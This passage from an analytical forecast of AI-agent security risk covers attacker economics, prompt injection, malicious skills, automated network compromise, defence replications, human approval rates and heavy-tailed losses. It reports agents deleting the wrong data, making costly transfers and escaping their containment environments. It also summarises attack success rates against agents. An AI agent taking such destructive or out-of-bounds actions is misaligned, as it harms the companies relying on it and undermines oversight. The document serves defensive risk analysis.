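Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, add time to the calculation. An attacker who already has a working exploit must decide when to pay for a new one. In their model, the attacker waits as long as

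C ÷ (r × N) > Δθ × δ ÷ (λ + δ)

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per compromised machine, and N is the number of machines. Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later.

Suppose a new exploit costs $50,000, and there are 100,000 machines, each worth $5 to the attacker. The left side is then 0.1. If λ is 0.6 and δ is 0.2, the right side is a quarter of Δθ, so the attacker waits unless the new exploit reaches at least another 40% of the machines. If the exploit costs only $5,000, reaching another 4% is enough.

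If an attacker already has a working exploit for a software version, exploiting a second flaw in that version gives access to no additional machines, so the attacker has no reason to develop another exploit. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one reliable exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to replace exploits that still work.

To test this, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, some of which covered three years. For each computer, they compared one attack with a later one. In every type of software, the most common pairing was two attacks on the same flaw. It took about 800 days for an attack on a new flaw to become more likely than a repeat of the old one. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), likewise found that an exploit lasts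 about two years before attackers replace it.

The evidence is weaker for the systems that matter most to agents. The data date from 2013 or earlier, and the results for servers were mixed, with little difference between attacks on new versions and attacks on other flaws in the same version. Attackers also tried a new Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, which does not look slow. But the model allows for such speed when an exploit costs almost nothing to write. As that cost (C) approaches zero, the reason to wait disappears, and attackers behave like the "all-powerful" opponent of older security theory, who uses every available flaw.

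The same logic helps explain why a gang that profits from stolen passwords might ignore prompt injection. A mailbox password gives the gang everything the owner's mail assistant can read, so injection adds few new victims and Δθ is small. Injection becomes more attractive where stolen passwords no longer work, for instance because logging in also requires a physical security key. The injection doesn't need the key because the agent is already logged in.

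Agent software also changes quickly. Allodi and Massacci found that the arrival of new exploits depends more on how often the software is updated than on how long attackers have known about a flaw. If that still holds, attackers will have to replace their exploits for frequently updated agent platforms more often than the two-year average. They may then prefer a stolen key, which usually keeps working after an update.

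### What criminals use AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Verizon published results from 11 months of this data in its 2026 breach report.

The median attacker used or researched AI help for 15 techniques in Verizon's version and 16 in the 12-month version. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of techniques and the risk an account posed, although a few years ago such breadth might have suggested a skilled, well-funded group.

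Attackers mostly used AI for preparation. They used 560 of the 832 accounts to develop malware, but only 54 to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most of the malware was of familiar kinds. According to Verizon, the median AI-assisted technique already appeared in 55 known malware examples, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

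So far, AI seems to have mainly made familiar attacks cheaper. This can give criminals less reason to switch to prompt injection, because AI also helps them make fake login pages and write exploits for published flaws. If AI halves the cost of every method, the most profitable one may well remain so.

However, the data can miss new methods. All 13,873 observations fitted techniques in the catalogue, but the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that conducts a whole attack and decides what to do next. Splitting such an attack into steps makes it look ordinary. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, yet it had built a system in which Claude Code carried out much of the work.

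The data also include only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. They leave out criminals who used other companies' models or downloaded a model and ran it privately. The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score measures how concerning an account's use of AI was, not whether an attack would succeed.

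### The Spanish breach

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, said that a victim had reported a breach of personal data in which the attacker used an AI agent, the first such report it had received. The agency's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes an agent that searched generic files for vulnerabilities and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own, found one, and could change personal data and see invoices.

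*Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency named neither the victim nor the model. The account comes from the victim's notification, which the agency had not yet analysed, and the agency warns that one case can't establish a trend.

The breach falls outside this forecast because the criminal's agent did the harm, and nothing in the account suggests that the victim was running an agent. It is still useful evidence about what attackers automate. Logging in and then exploiting a flaw in an application is a very ordinary way to break in, and an agent that can do this to a billing system can probably do it to a company's Langflow server too.

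### What a $168 break-in changes

The best estimate of the price of an automated attack comes from a test in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in model use and took 15.4 hours. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

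The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real attacks could therefore cost more or fail more often.

In the profit model, $168 is part of c, the cost per target. Verizon reports that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay and that the median payment was $139,875. If the average payment is close to the median, a successful ransomware attack earns about $43,000 on average (31% of $139,875). One success in roughly 260 attempts would then cover the $168 spent on each attempt.

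Computing costs no longer seem to be what holds ransomware attacks back, but the attacks still aren't close to free. The gang must choose victims, negotiate, launder the money and avoid arrest, and a better hacking model does little to help with most of this work.

The price of model use matters most for attacks that used to need an expert's time for each victim. The institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to get through The Last Ones, an older and easier test network. At $50 an hour, that is $1,000 per target. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each success must earn at least $10,000 to cover the expert's pay, but only $1,680 to cover model use at $168 per attempt. For many small companies that run their own agents, a successful attack would earn an amount between those two.

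Cheap models also weaken the argument from the dog's name. A model could read a million public profiles, or study a company's website and write an injection to suit its assistant, for far less than a person would charge. Attackers could then send tailored injections in bulk, although each one would still have to get past the assistant's model.

Criminals can't simply buy the model the institute tested, because the public version has safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are easier to misuse. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading ones four to seven months behind the best closed models in mid-2026. If that gap holds, an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability would appear between about March and June 2027. The institute cautions that open models may not match the most recent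 jumps in ability as quickly.

Open models are also cheaper to run. A long attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, so a lower price per attempt does not mean a lower price per completed run.

### Ordinary flaws or the agents themselves

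One forecast is that criminals will exploit ordinary software flaws in agent platforms as doing so gets cheaper. Cheaper exploits make it profitable to attack platforms with fewer users, and many agent frameworks and tool servers have few. An intruder who uses such a flaw doesn't have to get an instruction past a model, and the server often holds keys to several other services. Criminals already know how to use or sell those keys, and the intruders on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys looked for them.

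The weakness in this forecast is that exploits are getting cheaper for all software. Attackers still use only a small share of published flaws, and they might spend the money they save on attacking mail servers and routers instead. Agent platforms will attract a growing share of attacks only if a typical agent server is worth more to attackers than these other targets. The keys stored on it are a good reason to think so, but nobody has published a comparison of what attackers earn from each kind of target.

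The rival forecast is that agents will become the better target because they are so alike. Thousands of companies use the same few models, skills and tool servers, so one attack could work on all of them. Agents that can make payments are even more attractive targets, because attackers can take money directly instead of selling stolen data.

How similar agents are in their vulnerability depends on the attack. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the success of prompt injection varied widely between models, whereas malicious components often succeeded against all five. A criminal who wants one attack that works on most agents would therefore do better with a malicious skill than with a prompt injection sent by email. The ClawHavoc campaign used malicious skills.

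Shared models can also shorten the time an attack keeps working. Companies update their own servers one by one, but a model provider that learns of an injection can block it for every customer at once. If an injection earns $20,000 a day and lasts 10 days, it brings in $200,000. A server exploit that earns $2,000 a day but lasts 200 days brings in twice as much.

For 2027, ordinary flaws and malicious components seem more likely than injected messages to attract additional criminals. Both already work, and they fit the familiar methods that criminals use AI for. The forecast for 2028 is less certain, because companies could quickly give agents payment rights, and in the worked example a small increase can reverse the ranking. Both forecasts could also come true, since a flaw in a tool server that thousands of companies use would be both an ordinary software flaw and a shared weakness.

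### Markets, repeat campaigns and ransom demands

Criminal markets may provide the earliest evidence. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers mostly take their tools from a shared pool, often by buying or renting them, rather than building their own. They can already rent Atomic Stealer, the malware in the ClawHub skills. A similar service that sold prompt injections for a specific assistant, and updated them whenever the model changed, would suggest that customers were making money. Steady prices and returning customers over several months would be much better evidence than a single advertisement, because sellers of criminal tools sometimes cheat their buyers.

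If attackers are mainly drawn to ordinary flaws, the same markets should offer more exploits for agent platforms and more access to hacked servers. If access to a Langflow server sold for several times the price of access to an ordinary web server, that would mean criminals highly value the keys stored on it.

Attackers who want to avoid extra work reuse attacks that make money. One simple prompt injection that turns up at fifty companies over six months would therefore be stronger evidence that injection will cause most of the harm than a dozen ingenious ones that each appear once. Investigators could link such attacks through the wording of the message or the account that receives the money. If several gangs repeatedly used the same few Langflow flaws, that would instead support the forecast that ordinary software flaws will cause most of the harm.

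A ransom demand shows that an attacker expects the victim to pay, but it rarely reveals how the attacker got in. A gang that copied documents by using prompt injection on an AI assistant could send the same demand as one that broke in through an unpatched server. Ransom demands can therefore help forecasters only if investigators also publish the method of entry. Where agents can make payments, attackers may take the money directly and never send a demand. The first sign that prompt injection has become profitable might then be a rise in payment-fraud claims at banks and insurers from customers whose own agents sent the transfers.

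## How defenders' habits and tools change the mix

A type of failure can make up a larger share of incidents even if no attacker changes methods, because companies may have reduced other types. Suppose 1,000 agents have 100 incidents in a year: 50 from agent errors, 30 from misconfiguration and 20 from prompt injection. If their operators then put passwords on most of the open servers, misconfiguration incidents should fall. Prompt injection's share would then rise above 20%, provided the other two counts stayed the same.

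| Failure class | Before | After the fix | After the fix, if some attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 50 (50%) | 50 (67%) | 50 (59%) |
| Misconfiguration | 30 (30%) | 5 (7%) | 5 (6%) |
| Prompt injection | 20 (20%) | 20 (27%) | 30 (35%) |
| *Total* | 100 | 75 | 85 |

After the fix, prompt injection's share rises by a third, although its rate is still 20 per thousand agents. This effect is called displacement. If a fix removes a fraction f of a class whose share was S, every other class's share grows by a factor of

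1 ÷ (1 − f × S)

Here f is 25/30 and S is 30%, so the factor is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33.

In the last column, attackers who find the servers closed turn to injection, so its rate rises too. A forecaster can tell which of these happened only from the number of incidents per agent. The forecaster also has to estimate which problems defenders will fix first.

### How fast organisations fix things

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon. The median time organisations took to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws they fully fixed, since about three-quarters stayed at least partly open.

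The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix. At those rates, a company with 100 flaws one year and 150 the next would finish fixing 38 and then 39. It would be doing as much work as before, but the number left unfinished would rise from 62 to 111. This calculation is rough because it applies an overall rate to a median company.

Qualys' *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives similar evidence from the same report's data. Defenders patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them as exploited, 30% more than the year before. But the total grew by 78%, to 527.3 million, so the share patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Qualys sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits if companies worry about this backlog.

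Atkinson, in *Security Stagflation*, attributes the slowdown to AI making flaws easy to find while people still have to test, schedule and install each fix. He also reports a good objection from FIRST, the forum that oversees EPSS. Only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 are in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score above 10%, and FIRST says the amount of patching work that matters has barely changed. But Verizon's figures cover KEV flaws in 2025, so a large number of unimportant disclosures could explain the slowdown only if they took staff away from the important ones.

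Problems with accounts can last even longer. Verizon looked at cloud accounts run by third parties, the outside firms that other companies rely on. Only 23% of these firms fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, although half of all such problems were resolved within a month. The firms took almost eight months to resolve half of their problems with weak passwords and permissions. If they kept fixing half of what remained every eight months, about 35% would still be open after a year.

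### Which agent failures will probably last longest

These figures describe ordinary computing, so applying them to agents is an inference. Agent error, misconfiguration and credential abuse are likely to last longest because they depend on broad permissions. An excessive permission causes no trouble until an agent or an intruder misuses it, and removing it may stop the agent from working. Intruders also seldom need a software flaw to gain higher rights. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 83% of privilege escalation incidents involved no exploited vulnerability. The figure is Verizon's, but the centre recommends its own secure configuration standards in the same article.

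New agents add to the backlog of permission problems. If a company creates 10 problems a month and takes eight months to fix half of any batch, it will eventually have about 115 open. If it creates 20 a month, the backlog will grow to about 230, even if staff fix them as quickly as before.

An update can completely fix a known flaw, but researchers keep publishing new ones, so this kind of failure persists. Prompt injection may decline faster, because a model provider can add defenses for all its customers at once. A malicious component can stay on a machine long after a marketplace has deleted it.

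The order of misconfiguration and known flaws is doubtful because the eight-month and 43-day figures can't be compared directly. The eight-month figure comes from all the findings at third parties, while the 43-day figure appears to leave out unfinished fixes. The case for agent error is stronger, since many of its hazards are in a customer's own files and scripts, which no vendor's update will reach.

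### What defences did in the replications

In the ROGUE-AI study, Wang and colleagues ran about half of their replications with defences taken from the original incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The totals below combine their results for five models.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Sessions with harm | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | A rule in the agent's instructions, markers around outside text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 0–28% |
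| Checks on tools | Lists of allowed actions, limited credentials, spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 2–5% |
| Confirmation | A simulated user approves or refuses actions | 0 of 135 | 0% |
| Data-flow tracking | Software follows where data came from | 0 of 141 | 0% |

With instructions as the defence, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm, but Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39 sessions. When the researchers altered the attacks to get around a defence, some of the harm returned, mostly when the defence was checks on tools. They didn't try altered attacks on confirmation, so its perfect score comes from an easier test. They also tested each kind of defence on different replications, so the ranking is approximate.

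A defence that works very well against one failure can be useless against a similar one. In a replication where a tool changed after the user had approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the tool's description. The hash check wouldn't stop a tool that was hostile from the start. It might also have missed postmark-mcp, whose new version added a line of code and may have kept the same description.

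Data-flow tracking can stop an agent from sending private files to a stranger, but it probably does little to stop the agent from deleting the wrong files. If a company relied on it, agent errors would make up a growing share of the company's incidents.

Defences can also stop useful work. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Wang and colleagues think the agent either waited at the confirmation or had a necessary step refused. With data-flow tracking, the same model finished 18 of 27 (67%). The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, finished 21 of 27 (78%), compared with 154 of 234 (66%). The tasks differed between the groups, so these numbers don't show that confirmation helps, but the much lower completion rate seems to be specific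 to GPT-5.6-luna.

### Approval by real people

The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired. Real users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That number alone proves little, since most prompts are probably harmless.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of their approval prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic offers this check as part of its product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them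 less careful.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who approved actions one by one stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw, allowing 96 of 238. Much of the gap is probably because supervision was their main job, while Anthropic's testers were busy with code. In the initial sample, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action.

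The effect on the yearly rate of agent error can be written as

r = e × c × (1 − q)

As before, e is the number of hazards and c is the chance of harm at each. The new term, q, is the chance that the check stops the harmful step. In the earlier example, the agent caused 0.5 incidents a year without a check. A reviewer like Anthropic's testers lowers this to 0.43, and one like the supervisors in the other experiment lowers it to 0.20. An automated check that catches 89% of harmful steps lowers it to about 0.06. Two companies that both require a person to approve every action can therefore get very different results.

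*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers who don't sell agents, surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, they are most careful where a mistake would do the most harm. But people often overestimate how careful they are, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media.

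Companies could also ask for approval less often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model rated almost a million actions by customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Asking a person to approve only those actions would remove more than 99% of the prompts, but irreversible actions are hard to recognise beforehand. For example, an agent may wrongly treat deleting cloud placeholders as reversible, as if a copy remained.

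### What newer models change

Newer models make some of these mistakes less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a harm rate of 12% (95% interval 9% to 18%), compared with 15% for the best of the five other models, a difference that could be chance. But it avoided the harm in five replications where at least four of the other models repeated it, including the deletion of iCloud documents.

Progress has been faster against prompt injection, at least for some models. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average and against GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time. OpenAI's automatic review lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to about 6%. The test left out safeguards in both companies' own browser tools.

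Models have improved much less against malicious components, which they tend to treat as part of the task. GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 73% of the component replications run by Wang and colleagues, compared with 49% for GPT-5.6-luna, which is much cheaper to run.

Uneven progress also produces displacement. In the opening example, agents made 50 errors and suffered 20 injections. If new models halved the errors and cut the injections by 90%, 25 errors and 2 injections would remain, and agent error's share of the two classes would rise from 71% to 93%.

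### Early adopters and mature companies

Experience with agents doesn't by itself lead people to limit them. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a second. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, though Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for many users.

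In the comparison below, a mature company is one that gives its agents narrow permissions, regardless of how long it has used them. It keeps passwords to live systems away from its agents, requires approval for drastic actions, allows only components it has reviewed, and keeps its agent servers off the open internet.

An early adopter does none of this. *ASTELD* (2026) cites public reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet by late March 2026. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them (about 3%) through known flaws. OpenClaw also stored keys as plain text. A company can't count on its servers staying hidden, either. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used sources such as certificate logs, code repositories and internet-wide scanners to find about 640 active tool servers in July 2026.

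The next table gives invented yearly incident rates per 1,000 agents and the assumed share of each class of incident that remains after a company adopts the controls. As in the incident catalogues, agent error has the highest starting rate and prompt injection has a low one.

| Failure class | Early adopter | Share that remains | Mature company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 100 (50%) | 30% | 30 (54%) |
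| Misconfiguration | 40 (20%) | 10% | 4 (7%) |
| Malicious component | 20 (10%) | 30% | 6 (11%) |
| Credential abuse | 20 (10%) | 50% | 10 (18%) |
| Known flaw | 15 (8%) | 20% | 3 (5%) |
| Prompt injection | 4 (2%) | 50% | 2 (4%) |
| Zero-day | 1 (under 1%) | 100% | 1 (2%) |
| *Total* | 200 | | 56 |

The assumption for agent error comes from ROGUE-AI, where 44 of the 72 harmful incidents in the wild involved a wrong target or unchecked authority. Limited permissions and approval steps address both causes directly. If they prevented all 44, about 30% of the harmful incidents without an attacker would remain. The known-flaw figure assumes that attackers break into half of the 30 exploitable servers. Credential abuse falls only by half because agents still need some keys to do their work. Narrow permissions can limit the damage from zero-day attacks but don't prevent them.

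The mature company has 72% fewer incidents, but agent error still makes up about half of them. The bigger changes are among the attacks. Misconfiguration falls from second place to fourth, while the share from credential abuse almost doubles even though the number of those cases halves. If approval works poorly and 60% of agent errors remain, agent error rises to 70% of the mature company's incidents.

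Companies also differ in how closely they monitor their agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, 32% had one that wasn't real-time, and 8% had none. Another survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, found that 39% relied only on logs and monitoring after the fact to control sensitive agent actions. These figures are weaker evidence than the usage data because security vendors often pay for such surveys, as they did for two of the alliance's other surveys.

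Better monitoring can make a company's record look worse. Suppose an early adopter has four prompt injections per 1,000 agents and notices one, while a mature company has two per 1,000 and notices both. The mature company would report twice as many injections despite having half as many, and someone comparing their reports might conclude that the mature company's controls had failed.

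## Why the most frequent failure may not cause the most loss

Agent error made up about half of the incidents at both the early adopter and the mature company. Its share of the loss could be much smaller, because a deleted draft and an emptied bank account each count as one incident in the table comparing the two. The share of the loss also depends on the average loss per incident, which a few very large events can determine.

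### How a few events make up most of the loss

Suppose that in one year a company's agents delete the wrong files 90 times, costing $2,000 each time, and thieves use the agents to steal data twice, costing $150,000 each time. The deletions make up 98% of the incidents, but their total cost of $180,000 is less than the $300,000 lost to the two thefts.

Which class causes more loss in a given year also depends on luck. If thefts happen independently and average two a year, about 41% of years will have one theft or none, and in those years the deletions will cause more loss. Someone who judged by a single year could easily pick the wrong class.

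Losses that vary this widely often have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is (m ÷ x)ᵃ, where a higher value of a makes large losses rarer. As long as a is greater than 1, the average loss is

m × a ÷ (a − 1)

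The average is twice the smallest loss when a is 2, and six times the smallest loss when a is 1.2. With a smallest loss of $10,000, the distribution looks like this:

| a | Median loss | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | Share of total loss from the costliest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12,600 | $15,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 2 | $14,100 | $20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
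| 1.2 | $17,800 | $60,000 | 1 in 250 | 46% |

Lowering a from 2 to 1.2 raises the median loss by only a quarter but triples the average loss. Two failure classes could therefore look much alike in ordinary incidents and still differ threefold in total loss. A small sample makes the difference harder to detect. If a is 1.2 and a forecaster has dollar figures for 20 incidents, the sample has an 82% chance of containing none of the costliest 1% of incidents, which cause nearly half the total loss.

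When a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. In practice, the average recorded loss would tend to keep rising as new incidents came in, until some limit on losses, such as how much the victims own, stopped the rise.

### What cyber losses look like

Much of the statistical work on breaches measures exposed records instead of money. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) asked whether US data breaches were getting larger or more frequent. They used the 2,253 breaches that had a record count from a nonprofit's list of 4,571 made public since 2005. The sizes spanned eight orders of magnitude, so one giant breach could change a year's average. They fitted models that allow for such extremes and found no increase in size or frequency over the decade.

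The breach sizes best fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. This distribution also has a heavy tail, but its average is always finite. The largest breaches departed from the fitted curve, so the model is least reliable for the events that contribute most to the total. The number of records breached is also hard to convert into money. Edwards and colleagues projected that three years of breaches would cost between $4 billion and $179 billion, depending on the cost model.

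Later studies of financial losses do find growth. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study*, which uses insurance claims, found that losses rose 80% between 2019 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose about 23%. These results don't refute the earlier paper, whose data ended in 2015 and measured something other than money.

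The main cost studies give very different figures for a breach:

| Study | What it covers | Median | Average | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | Publicly reported losses, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% exceed $32 million |
| Verizon | Paid US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Over $1 million | 2.5% exceed $5 million |
| IBM | Breaches at 602 organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Not given | $4.99 million | Not given |

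The last row comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*. Its average is 60 times the median in the insurance data, but much of that gap arises because one figure is an average and the other is a median. Verizon withholds its exact average and says only that it is in seven figures. Only 10% of its claims exceed $920,000, so more than nine in ten cost less than the average.

Cyentia Institute's loss figures also fit a heavy tail. A log-normal distribution with the same median and average would put the top 5% of losses above about $37 million, close to the $32 million the institute reports. The distribution that fitted record counts therefore seems to roughly fit financial losses too.

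Each study misses part of the range of losses. Cyentia Institute relies on lawsuits, company filings and other public documents, which mostly show direct costs and leave out harm such as reputational damage. Verizon adds each policy's deductible to the insured loss but excludes claims that paid nothing, so its data omit many small losses, and policy limits cut off some of the largest. IBM's sample has no very small or very large breaches. They ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That article also gives $6 million as the global average cost of a breach, but IBM (2026) reports that figure only for AI-enabled breaches.

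Losses in insurers' own portfolios are similarly concentrated in large claims. In an analysis of more than 300 cyber claims at AXA XL, those above $1 million made up 88% of losses over a decade, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses*.

### Which causes cost the most

The data from Cyentia Institute allow a comparison between accidents and attacks. These are its estimates for 2024:

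| Cause | Median loss | Level that one loss in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure or insider misuse | $6,900 | $1.6 million |
| System intrusion | $1.3 million | $7.4 million |
| Ransomware | $3.2 million | $27.6 million |

The median ransomware loss is more than 460 times the median loss from accidental leaks, but at the higher percentile the ratio is only 17. Most accidental leaks cost little, while a minority cost hundreds of times the median. Disclosure laws probably exaggerate the difference in medians by bringing even minor leaks into the public record.

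For agents, the average attack doesn't have to be nearly that much worse than the average accident for attacks to cause most of the loss. The ROGUE-AI catalogue has 62 harmful incidents without an attacker and 10 with one, so attacks would cause more total loss if the average attack caused more than 6.2 times as much as the average accident. The true threshold is probably lower, since the catalogue excludes most break-ins through stolen keys and open servers.

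But the cost of leaks may be a poor guide to the cost of agent errors, because agents delete data or stop systems from working more often than they leak data. About 10% of the claims that Verizon studied included business lost to interruptions, and those losses made up about 22% of costs. An agent that takes down a shop's ordering system could cost the shop as much as an intruder who does the same.

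Insurance data also show that the most common kind of incident can differ from the most expensive. The broker Willis found that data breaches led to the most claims but ransomware caused the most severe losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). The average ransomware loss was $5.3 million, and the largest exceeded $500 million. In Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), extortion accounted for 5.8% of the insurer's claims and 73% of its losses in the first half of 2026.

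85.3% of those losses began with an attacker deceiving a person, and 7.0% began with a known vulnerability. Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection, attacks on models or misuse of agents. This suggests such losses were rare among its clients, which are mostly mid-size and large companies. The evidence is limited, though, because only 3.4% of claims in that half-year had produced any loss.

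Shares of loss can also change quickly. Incidents at suppliers caused 81.5% of losses at Resilience in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% two years later. The share fell because the 2026 claims included nothing like the earlier attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK Global, each of which interrupted business at many customers for weeks. A forecast that treated either half-year as typical would have been badly wrong about the other.

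The largest losses don't necessarily require unusual methods. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 extreme events and found that most came from familiar weaknesses and well-resourced attackers. Attacks on AI systems seem to exploit familiar weaknesses too. More than 20% of the organisations that IBM studied reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). The 27% figures are shares of breaches, so they don't show which cause cost the most.

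### What agent incidents have cost

The incident catalogues contain hardly any of the financial figures this calculation needs. Kumar and colleagues created a field for financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few sources gave an amount. They don't report how many of the 487 records lack one. Wang and colleagues labelled the type of harm but not its cost. After data loss, the most common harms were data disclosure and agents escaping the environment meant to contain them, with 10 incidents each.

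Some of the best-known cases do have a measure of size, but it is seldom in dollars:

| Incident | Failure class | Documented size |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Agent error | Records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies |
| OpenClaw mailbox | Agent error | More than 200 emails |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Agent error | Tokens worth about $441,000 |
| Kiro outage | Agent error or misconfiguration | About 13 hours |
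| LiteLLM compromise | Malicious component | More than 119,000 downloads |

Even the dollar figure is uncertain. For the cryptocurrency transfer, Wang and colleagues cite sources in which the tokens are worth $250,000 in one headline and $442,000 in another, possibly because the token's price changed. For the deletion at DataTalks.Club, they cite an account by the owner, who mentions in the title paying 10% more for cloud hosting afterwards. That increase doesn't include the owner's time or any harm to users.

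The same deletion can cause very different losses, so record counts don't solve the problem. Jason Lemkin recovered the Replit data, so the lasting damage may have been mostly lost work. The same command could have forced a small business without a usable backup to close. The average loss from agent error therefore depends partly on how many companies keep backups that their agents can't delete, which nobody knows.

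This evidence doesn't show whether agent error or attacks have cost more so far. The $441,000 transfer shows that an error can be expensive, but treating it as the average would overstate the cost of errors, because expensive ones are more likely to make the news. Recorded losses from attacks are too low because some thefts go undetected. Insurers could provide a better estimate if they recorded whether an agent took the harmful step and published the amounts of small claims as well as large ones.

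### When one fault hits many agents

The examples so far treat incidents as separate events. But many agents run the same model, install the same packages and keep the same default settings, so one fault can make thousands of them fail at once, which is called correlated failure.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. Their failures could be independent, or they could all come from a single fault in a shared package that affects either every company or none.

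| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than $2 million | Less than 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if the shared fault occurs | Does not apply | $100 million |

Each company faces the same risk in both cases, but their insurer does not. In the second case, the insurer collects premiums for decades on average and then has to pay $100 million at once. Adding more customers who use the same package would only increase that payment.

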